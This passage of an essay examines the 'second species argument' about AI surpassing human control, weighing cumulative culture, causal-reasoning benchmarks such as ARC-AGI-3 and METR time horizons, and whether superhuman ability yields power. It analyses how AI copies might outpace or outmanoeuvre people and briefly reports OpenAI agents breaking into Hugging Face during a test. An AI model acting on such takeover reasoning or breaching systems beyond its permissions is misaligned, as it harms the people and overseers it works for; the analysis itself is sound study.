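Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that most accounts of cumulative culture concentrate on social abilities such as teaching and imitation, and play down the ability to reason about physical things. Selective copying needs variants to select from. Random changes can supply some, but most of them make a complicated object worse. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people with nobody to copy still made baskets and improved them, presumably because they could predict what would hold together.

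The history of the Greenland kayak shows both processes. When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters couldn't use them from kayaks, because the kayak veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824, a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a way to steady it. He trailed a line behind the boat, which didn't work, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come off. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but they were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline. The plate worked there, and over the next 50 years it developed into the modern keel.

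Boyd and colleagues use this story to show how innovations arise from accident and copying, and the decisive change was an accident. But it could not have happened without Reimer, who had a goal, a rough idea of what was causing the problem and an analogy with ships. The younger hunters also had to notice that they could now shoot.

Following custom sometimes works better than reasoning. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who relied on her own judgement would stop when the bitterness had gone, and slowly poison her family. Children seem well suited to learning such customs. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some obviously unnecessary steps, children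 copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the useless ones.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies that a cook who doesn't know the reason for a step can't adapt it when her materials or surroundings change. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed conditions. But while conditions stay the same, following custom works better than relying on a poor causal model.

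Step 1 is therefore too strong. Causal reasoning helps people invent, choose and adapt techniques, but without inherited knowledge it did not keep Franklin's men alive. We also cannot say what percentage of human dominance is due to causal reasoning and what percentage to inherited knowledge, because each makes the other more useful. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that causal reasoning is one of the abilities that made human culture so powerful.

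### Cooperation, energy and open-ended culture

Culture depends on people being willing to share what they know. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) trace the human form of culture to how foragers live. Foragers often move between camps and cooperate with non-relatives, so ideas spread far beyond the family and individuals can specialise.

The scale of this cooperation has grown enormously. *Trust and Cooperation* notes that civilisation has changed dramatically in about the last 10,000 years, partly because people cooperate in new ways, and that the change was too fast for genetic evolution to be the likely cause. If so, most of the growth in human power since then has come from something other than better brains. A fixed level of individual ability may have been necessary for that growth, but it can't explain why humans, after living alongside gorillas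 as foragers for so long, now decide whether gorillas keep their forests.

The biologist Roland Ennos attributes human dominance to the control of energy. A spear-thrower relies on the arm's effort at the moment of throwing, whereas a bow stores energy outside the body and releases it all at once. Fire, oxen and engines let people use much more energy than their own muscles supply. But having energy nearby isn't enough without the knowledge to use it. Franklin's men starved on an island whose main harbour has a Netsilik name meaning "lots of fat". For people who knew how to hunt seals and carve lamps, seal fat was both food and fuel. Energy therefore explains how knowledge turns into physical power, and why a lack of fuel or machines limits that power, but not how humans got the knowledge.

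Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman claim that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, which is different from being cumulative. Each chain that worked on the wheel accumulated improvements, but only towards a fixed maximum. Reimer's keel combined a kayak with part of a ship so that a hunter could use a gun, and each of these could be combined with something else. A culture with 10 techniques has 45 possible pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. If Morgan and Feldman are right, an animal tradition could improve for a million years and still not lead to a kayak. In that case, humans have already passed the threshold of open-endedness, and an AI could only explore the possibilities faster.

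### Could an AI have better culture?

If culture is decisive, a brilliant machine that works alone is like Franklin's crew. It may reason very well and still lack thousands of details that nobody could deduce. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine thinks in isolation for a week and produces a plan to run the world.

Real language models, however, start with far more of human culture than any person could read, because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing. A developer can copy a trained system exactly, and the copies can share what they learn. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when the people who could make it died, but a stored copy of an AI keeps its skills. In Henrich's model, people learn from a friend only half the time, whereas copying a file works every time. The cultural niche may therefore strengthen the second species argument, because the more of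 human power comes from accumulating and sharing knowledge, the more a machine would gain by being better at both.

The size of this advantage depends partly on experience, which copying does not create. Boyd and colleagues mention a book on Arctic hunting that devotes four chapters to sea ice. Someone who had memorised all four would still be unwise to walk out on the ice alone. In many societies adults rarely explain what they do, and children learn by watching and practising. As a result, much of this knowledge has never been written down. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* argues that even trial and error works best within arrangements such as apprenticeships, which give learners suitable things to try.

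An AI that learned only from text would be like the imitators who rely on other people's discoveries. If more and more of that text came from other AI systems, mistakes and outdated techniques could circulate for a long time before anything exposed them. To avoid this, the AI would need to try things and see what happens. Where results are fast and accurate, as when a program either runs or fails, many copies of the AI could gather experience far more quickly than people do. Where results are slow, as with growing a crop or testing a drug on patients, copies could run many trials at once but couldn't make any single trial much shorter.

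Many copies of one AI system can be less inventive than the same number of independent systems. If each of 100 systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If they are identical and always make the same choices, it stays at 1 in 1,000. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the copies different tasks or adding randomness, but this loses some of the uniformity that made copying attractive. The participants who held on to a misleading theory of the wheel illustrate the risk of everyone inheriting the same starting point.

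Institutions and trust are even harder to copy. An AI can learn everything published about banking and still have no depositors. It can work within human institutions, but then it depends on people who may shut it out. Copies of an AI might cooperate more easily than strangers do, provided they really have the same goals.

The largest difference between an AI's position and that of early humans is the opponent. Gorillas had no cumulative culture to match the human one, whereas an AI would face people who already have the culture it learned from and could copy many of its discoveries once they saw them. Its advantage would be limited to what it had learned and they had not, and would last only until they learned it too. Transmitting knowledge better than people do would keep an AI from being helpless on its own, but wouldn't guarantee that it stayed ahead.

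The explanations of human dominance therefore lead to different predictions about AI:

| Explanation | One very capable AI, cut off from others | Many AI copies that share what they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Powerful, because it can work out most of what it needs | More powerful, because it can carry out more plans at once |
| Cumulative culture | Weak, like a stranded explorer | Powerful if the copies gather varied experience and keep what works |
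| Large-scale cooperation | Weak until people or other systems work with it | Powerful if the copies stay coordinated and people deal with them |
| Control of energy | Weak without machines and fuel | Limited by the machines and electricity they control |
| Open-ended culture | Able to learn what people can, with no advantage in kind | Faster than people at combining techniques, but not different in kind |

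## How far AI systems have general causal reasoning

An AI trained on human writing inherits a vast number of statements about causes, but it might repeat them without being able to use them. "Causal reasoning" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others. The village healer and her herb illustrate each one:

- *Reciting causal facts.* She says that the herb lowers fevers because everyone says so.
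- *Computing from a given causal graph.* Someone tells her what affects what, and she works out how many patients would recover if they all took the herb.
- *Discovering causes by intervening.* Nobody knows whether the herb works, so she chooses whom to treat and learns from the results.
- *Carrying out long plans in a changing world.* She tries to keep the village free of fever for ten years while supplies run low and new illnesses arrive.

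### Reciting causal facts

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other in 97 per cent of pairs from a standard collection, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier algorithm. Earlier algorithms looked for the direction of causation in the measurements, whereas GPT-4 was given only the names of the variables. One pair was altitude and temperature, and anyone who has read that mountain tops are cold can answer that without data. The researchers argued that memorised test answers could not explain all their results, because the models also did well on datasets newer than their training data. However, those datasets could still test facts that were in the training data.

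Zečević, Willig and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models cannot be causal. They conjectured that a model that answers causal questions correctly has learned a correlation between statements about causes. The sentence "it gets colder as you climb" records somebody else's causal knowledge, and a model can learn that its words go together just as it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper". They also found that the models of the time were weak even at repeating causal knowledge in this way.

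This was a good objection to the 97 per cent figure. It matters less for everyday planning, because most of what people know about causes also comes from others. The cooks who detoxify manioc, for example, do so without knowing why each step is there. But if models only repeat what is in text, they should fail at problems whose answers have never been written down.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) gives a related reason to expect failure: training data records what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone rarely settle what an intervention would do. But human writing also records interventions, in reports of experiments, repairs and failed recipes. Developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model acts and gets a reward when it succeeds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such models must lack causal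 knowledge, so researchers have to test them.

### Computing from a given causal graph

Inventing the variables is a simple way to prevent recitation. *Think Fast* (2026) does this in a test of 5,250 questions, each of which contains every rule needed to answer it. For example, a substance called Dextranol becomes active when another called Rexvultane is toxic, unless a third blocks the effect. Rexvultane starts out dormant, and the model has to name the one change that would make Dextranol active, which is to make Rexvultane toxic. In harder questions, the model has to trace the effect back through a chain of up to 15 links.

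This is a small-scale version of goal-to-action mapping. The researchers also made the models answer without first writing out their reasoning, which makes long chains much harder. In a follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on the whole suite. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) The post lists causal reasoning among the tasks on which Astra did clearly better than earlier models. It estimates that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra can do tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

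A system that only repeated its training text could not solve these problems, because the substances are made up. A short conventional program could solve all of them, though, once someone had translated the rules into code. The result shows that a language model can use a causal model given to it in words. That is useful, but the hard part of most real problems is getting the causal model.

Models have done less well at other kinds of calculation. In Corr2Cause, a model reads a list of correlations and decides which causal claims follow from them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that seventeen language models, including GPT-4, performed near chance on it in research published in 2024, and that extra training helped only until the form of the questions changed. Those models are now old, but counterfactual questions were still causing trouble in 2026. According to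 *Better Think Thrice*, a model has to notice that the question has changed the facts and then reason consistently from the changed facts, and models often fail to do both. An agent can choose its next action without counterfactuals, but it needs them to learn from a failure. A healer whose patient has died can't improve her treatment much unless she can judge whether the herb caused the death.

### Experiments with blicket detectors

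A *blicket detector* is a box that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. Blickets look like any other object, so people can identify them only by their effect on the box. Sometimes one blicket is enough to activate the box, and sometimes several are needed at once. Adults who only watch a demonstration tend to assume that one is enough, even when the evidence favours needing several, and young children make this mistake less often. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* describes a 2025 study in which AI agents had the same bias as the adults.

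In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models ran their own experiments. Each player could test any combination of four objects, then had to say which were "nexioms", a name chosen to make the task less familiar, and whether a machine needed all the nexioms or any one of them. The table shows how often players got both answers right.

| | Machine needs all the nexioms | Any one nexiom is enough |
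|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| gpt-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| gpt-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

In the study by Samiei and colleagues, gpt-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. They emphasise that even strong models fell short of the top humans on the harder rule, but they define the top humans as participants who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

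Neither the adults nor gpt-5 were very efficient. Suppose two of the four objects are nexioms. If either one can turn the machine on, testing each object alone identifies both in four tests. If the machine needs both, those tests all fail, but the player can then test all the objects except one, leaving out each in turn. The machine stays off only when a nexiom is missing, so eight tests are always enough. When the machine needed both, successful adults used 11.2 tests on average, and gpt-5 used 10.4 when it succeeded.

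The 24 trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because they consist of six arrangements repeated four times, with settings that make a model's answers vary as little as possible. The puzzle is also not new to the models, whatever the objects are called. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public collection of exercises for training models, includes blicket problems, although the model only interprets results in them and does not choose the tests. Still, gpt-5, a 2025 model, could plan experiments and use the results to identify a hidden property, and Penn and colleagues think only humans can reason about hidden causes. However, the players knew from the instructions that such a property existed, and there were only 32 possible explanations.

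### Finding both the rules and the goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that gives the player much less help. The player sees a grid and some controls but no instructions, and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. An AI's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with the median person who completed the same level. People can solve every game, but they also waste moves, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

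When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, as rescored in April. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness* and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, shows it what is happening and carries out its moves. Astra played the same games both times, so the gap between its two scores is not due to improvement in the model.

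The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI designed Astra to work this way. The company had complained in July that ARC Prize's harness discarded its models' reasoning after every action. When OpenAI turned on the two memory features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

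Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, but 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. Oddly, it did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little (17.5 per cent). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the notes, which the harness preserves.

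The Standard score is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times as high. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human players remembered their reasoning between moves. On that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

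In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and a sequence of planned moves, using a compact notation of its own. In a different set-up, where it could also write and run programs, it wrote one to solve a maze, then added rules for combat and for patrols that moved around the maze. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. This is much better evidence of a causal model than a high score alone, because it shows that Astra predicted the effects of its actions and checked those predictions.

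The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence. There is some evidence from games that involve chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and there is a lot of advice online about the original.

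### How long a task can be

Outside games, the best-known measure of how well AI carries out long plans is the *time horizon* developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half its attempts. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take much less than 12 hours to finish a task of that length.

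METR (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, as measured by Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

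The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the human time by a given factor also does not raise difficulty by a fixed amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

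A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for a plan that has to work. Suppose an AI completes 12-hour tasks half the time and is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in every hour. It would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task of just under four hours, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents' mistakes are not equally likely in every hour of a task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. With a constant hourly chance of a mistake, doubling the length of the task would cut 46 per cent to about 21 per cent, but the agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The type of work made a larger difference than its length. Agents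 succeeded at 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs and 25 per cent of attempts to write the code that runs finished models.

Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, uses similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the benchmarks are misleading. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR uses the times of skilled outsiders, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. The 80 per cent threshold also makes the gap look larger, since OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take a person several hours. But Naam is right that a long horizon on tidy software tasks is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail at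 a short, messy one.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research question, because success is vague and may take months to appear. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents are still weak at research judgement and planning experiments. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people much effort to correct.

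METR tested models on work of this kind in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented an update with longer and more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

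Mapping goals to actions takes judgement, because real goals are rarely as definite as "make Dextranol active". Someone who asks for a useful test has many requirements she has never written down. An agent that misreads them can carry out its plan perfectly and still produce the wrong outcome.

### Cultural technologies or agents

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models are less like intelligent agents than like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking whether a language model is cleverer than a person is like asking whether a library is. The view fits well with the importance of cumulative culture in human history, and it explains why a model can reproduce a huge number of causal facts without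 having discovered any of them.

If models only passed on what people had already found, they should do badly at discovering things for themselves. But in the nexiom study, which Gopnik also co-wrote, gpt-5 was better at this than the average adult. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against the view, because ARC Prize made new games and Astra had to discover their rules by acting. The library comparison also fits poorly with incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. A large model connected to memory and tools can be an agent, even if the model alone is not.

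The view has held up better, though, as a description of how people use the systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and concluded that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers still controlled the work, and that much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

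Philosophers disagree about whether general intelligence requires having goals of one's own. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues claimed that current AI is already generally intelligent. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they replied that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). One reader objected that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. The ability to link goals to actions starts from a given goal, so the Oracle's lack of initiative doesn't count against it. But the ability does include adapting to new situations and choosing sub-goals. Astra did both in the ARC-AGI-3 games, within the games' narrow limits.

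### Shown, uneven and untested

The best systems can calculate the effects of interventions from rules they have just read, and they can discover the rules of a small, stable world by experimenting in it. This is enough to reject the claim that language models can only parrot their training data. Performance on long tasks is uneven. An agent may finish several hours of programming and then fail at a shorter job that depends on judgement. These results go out of date quickly. Zvi's *AI #196* notes that by late November OpenAI had already released Astra 6.2 and Google had released Gemini Neon.

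None of these tests measures how well an AI copes when the world changes partway through a plan, which is the kind of competence Richens and Everitt's theorem requires. A version of ARC-AGI-3 could test this by announcing, halfway through a game, that two controls had swapped functions, then checking whether the AI changed its plan before its next move.

Researchers also haven't tested whether an AI would notice a variable that nobody had pointed out. Nexiom players know that the answer lies in the four objects, and everything that matters in an ARC-AGI-3 game is on the screen. But nobody had told Jens Reimer that the way to steady his kayak would be at the stern, below the waterline. The games also have no opponent who studies the player and changes tactics. The patrols in the maze move, but they don't change tactics, so Astra could write a program to predict them.

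## Whether ability above the human level would add much

Suppose developers close these gaps and an AI links goals to actions better than any person does. Step 3 of the second species argument assumes that the extra ability would make a practical difference. Humans' control over gorillas would be stronger evidence for this if more intelligent species generally had more control, but comparisons between other species suggest that they don't.

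### Clever animals that don't rule

In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, the writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it. The post's examples are that chimpanzees don't rule mice, elephants don't rule moths, and lions and leopards live alongside chimpanzees and quite often kill them.

Intelligence helps animals but also has drawbacks. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, cites a study in which bird species with relatively large brains had lower death rates in the wild. In another study he cites, larger-brained mammals were at greater risk of extinction, because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

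This pattern doesn't show that extra ability is useless. The visitor at the panel of twenty switches gets three tries before the guard throws her out. If she knows the correct positions of ten switches, her chance of opening the door is 0.3 per cent. With sixteen it is 19 per cent, with eighteen it is 75 per cent, and with nineteen she is certain to get in. Her chance stays low until she knows most of the switches, even though her knowledge grows steadily. Chimpanzees may likewise know far more than mice and still know too little to keep leopards away.

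Learning the last switch gains her nothing, because nineteen were enough to open the door. More ability would help her only if some other door worth opening needed more than nineteen switches.

### Thresholds and gradients

The *threshold reading* is that humans crossed a threshold no other animal has crossed, and that there is no comparable threshold above it. The *gradient reading* is that the returns to ability grow once reasoning is general and keep growing past the human level.

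In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) sets out the case for a threshold in detail but rejects it. The argument is that humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but humans are also far more numerous and can share what they know. The more of human success comes from sharing knowledge, the less comes from the power of a single brain. On this view, a species can start accumulating knowledge only once, so an AI couldn't repeat that gain.

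One reply is that humans may be only just past the threshold, since they share knowledge slowly and lose much of it on the way. But going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. Suppose a population's knowledge is its size multiplied by the share of each member's discoveries that reaches the others. A thousand people who pass on 1 per cent would then know more than a hundred million animals that pass on nothing. But a hundred million people who pass on 1 per cent would know a thousand times as much as a thousand machines that pass on everything, so it would take a million machines to match them. That is a serious obstacle for a few machines, but much less of one for software that anyone with enough computers can copy.

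Yudkowsky also argues that if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit, the printing press should have added little, yet the industrial revolution came after it. This is suggestive, but many other things changed in the centuries between the two.

The growth of the human brain is better evidence. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with slightly less energy. If more thinking would bring no benefit, natural selection should shrink the brain, just as someone whose rooms are bright enough spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so for much of human evolution, additional thinking must have been worth the extra energy.

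This is evidence that greater ability brings more power up to the human level, but it is weaker evidence about what happens above it. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky infers that recent natural selection has not strongly favoured bigger brains. Natural selection rewards surviving offspring, which is different from power. John von Neumann, the mathematician Yudkowsky uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.

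Another argument that ability could go above the human level is that evolution raises ability slowly, so the first species able to build a civilisation should be only barely able to do so. But Klotz dates *Homo sapiens* to roughly 300,000 years ago and the start of farming to only 10,000 years ago. Evolution therefore had plenty of time to raise human ability past that minimum, although it may not have done so.

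The threshold reading explains why other animals have so little control, but it doesn't show that humans have crossed the last threshold. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that humans have crossed several, but finds it very unlikely that none remain. Ruling out further gains would require a reason to think that human understanding is already complete.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch offers such a reason. He calls humans *universal explainers*, meaning they can in principle understand anything any mind can. In his view, a machine could think faster and remember more, but it could never have an idea that was permanently beyond people. The claim resembles Turing-completeness, which also concerns what is possible in principle, however long it takes.

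Yudkowsky considers a similar idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which, according to a "General Intelligence Theorem", human-level minds can already think about anything thinkable. He replies that computational universality is too easy to achieve. Some people will never understand linear algebra, but if such a person were immortal and never got bored, she could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. She still wouldn't understand the correct proofs written on the tape.

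Deutsch's claim is about explanations, so this example doesn't refute it. With a good enough teacher, she might understand. But power also depends on how soon someone understands, because a defence worked out too late is useless, however well its inventor understands it. Yudkowsky estimates that a processor from 2013 performs about 10¹⁴ steps in a day. Someone who wrote down one step a second would need more than three million years to do the same work.

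A difference in "only speed and memory" can therefore be very large. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carries on. He expects he would soon be overwhelmed, although he would be only about thirty times slower than the others. An AI that thought ten thousand times faster than a person could do a century of thinking in under four days.

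A defender of Deutsch could answer that people can use fast computers too. Using them helps when a person can check the result quickly, as with a proposed password or a proof that a program can verify. It helps less when checking a plan takes as long as making it. Someone who acts on a machine's advice without time to check it relies on the machine's judgement.

Shapira accepts a threshold of this kind but thinks better thinkers could still crush humanity. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, he says that a rat can't wonder what the world will be like in a hundred years, whereas most people can ask most of the interesting questions. His opponent, Lumpenspace, answers that a superintelligence would then be on the same side of the threshold as humans, and not very far from them. This is a good objection to comparing humans with rats or gorillas, but it doesn't affect the argument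 from speed, which would hold even if people could follow every thought the AI had.

### How much headroom there is

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, argues that ability above the human level can bring large gains only on tasks that are neither very easy nor very hard. Noughts and crosses is so easy that people already play it almost perfectly, while some other tasks are so hard that no mind could do them well.

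The limits of the brain suggest that many tasks are too hard for humans but possible for a more capable mind. Neurons fire roughly a hundred times a second, so the brain can take at most about a hundred steps in sequence each second, however many others run in parallel. A calculation with a million steps, each depending on the last, would take nearly three hours even if every firing counted as a step. Yudkowsky adds that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that they play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting tigers.

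The argument from evolution is strongest for tasks that people took up recently, such as mathematics and programming. It is weaker for dealing with other people, because Yudkowsky describes the brain as mostly adapted to modelling and outwitting other humans. If he is right, a machine might surpass humans by less at manipulating people than at designing computer chips.

Machines have already passed people in several fields. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also describes AI systems that have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. In 2013 Yudkowsky named mathematics as a field limited only by the speed of human thought, so one would expect early gains there. These cases show that humans were not near the limit of what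 is possible in those fields, but they don't show the same for running a country or winning a war, where nobody can practise millions of times and get an immediate score.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. More computing power lets a machine think faster and hold more in working memory. It also lets developers run more copies, which can share what they have learned. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply effective computing power by 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. The combined increase is about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

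How much more able the machines would become depends on how ability grows with computing. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability, the decade's ten-billionfold increase in computing would raise ability by ten equal steps. If ability grows in proportion to computing, it would also increase ten-billionfold. Genewein and colleagues regard both rates, and anything between them, as possible.

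### Chaos

Some limits apply to every mind. In a *chaotic* system, small errors about the present grow exponentially into large errors about the future. Heninger and Johnson's main example is the weather. Simulations of the atmosphere are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day. A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more precisely can forecast about ten days further ahead, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about twenty days. Heninger and Johnson note that the most precise measurement ever made, of the electron's magnetism, has nine significant digits. If a forecaster could measure the whole atmosphere that well, an error of one part in a billion would still grow as large as the quantity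 being measured in about thirty days. Better instruments can't remove all the uncertainty, because some of it comes from the behaviour of atoms.

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the idea, which they quote from Laplace, that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future. They also think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If so, even a superintelligence might struggle to keep precise control of a person for long. They regard it as an open question whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

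Readers of the post replied that an agent can choose plans that don't need long forecasts. People cope with storms by building roofs, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it. Checking regularly also helps. If errors double daily, an agent that measures and corrects every day never faces more than twice its original error, while one that plans once and never checks again faces about a billion times its original error after thirty days. A fraudster who writes to ten thousand people doesn't have to predict what any one of them will do, because a few replies are enough.

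The reply works best when nobody interferes. One reader suggested that chaos even makes a system easier to steer, since a tiny push can have large effects. Another answered that opponents who watch closely can cancel the push and can base their decisions on randomness that the agent can't predict or influence. For example, nobody can predict a door code that a guard sets by rolling dice, but the guard might still take a bribe. Chaos therefore limits long, exact plans against attentive opponents much more than it limits simple plans that work whatever those opponents do.

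### Hard problems and slow experiments

Computation has a similar limit. In many problems, the number of possible solutions grows so quickly that a slightly larger problem takes enormously more work. Each additional switch on the panel doubles the number of settings, so a computer a million times faster can search panels with only about twenty more switches. Yudkowsky describes a scenario based on this idea, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle", where millions of von Neumanns achieve only slightly more than one would, and ever faster chips are hardly worth building.

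Yudkowsky doubts that ordinary thinking works this way, because the gains from human evolution didn't require a hundredfold increase in brain size. A planner can also avoid much of the search. The visitor who traces the wires doesn't have to try every setting, and a delivery company can accept a route slightly longer than the best one. Some problems have no such shortcut. A well-made secret code is meant to have none, so it could protect a defender from a far more capable attacker, as long as the attacker can't steal the key.

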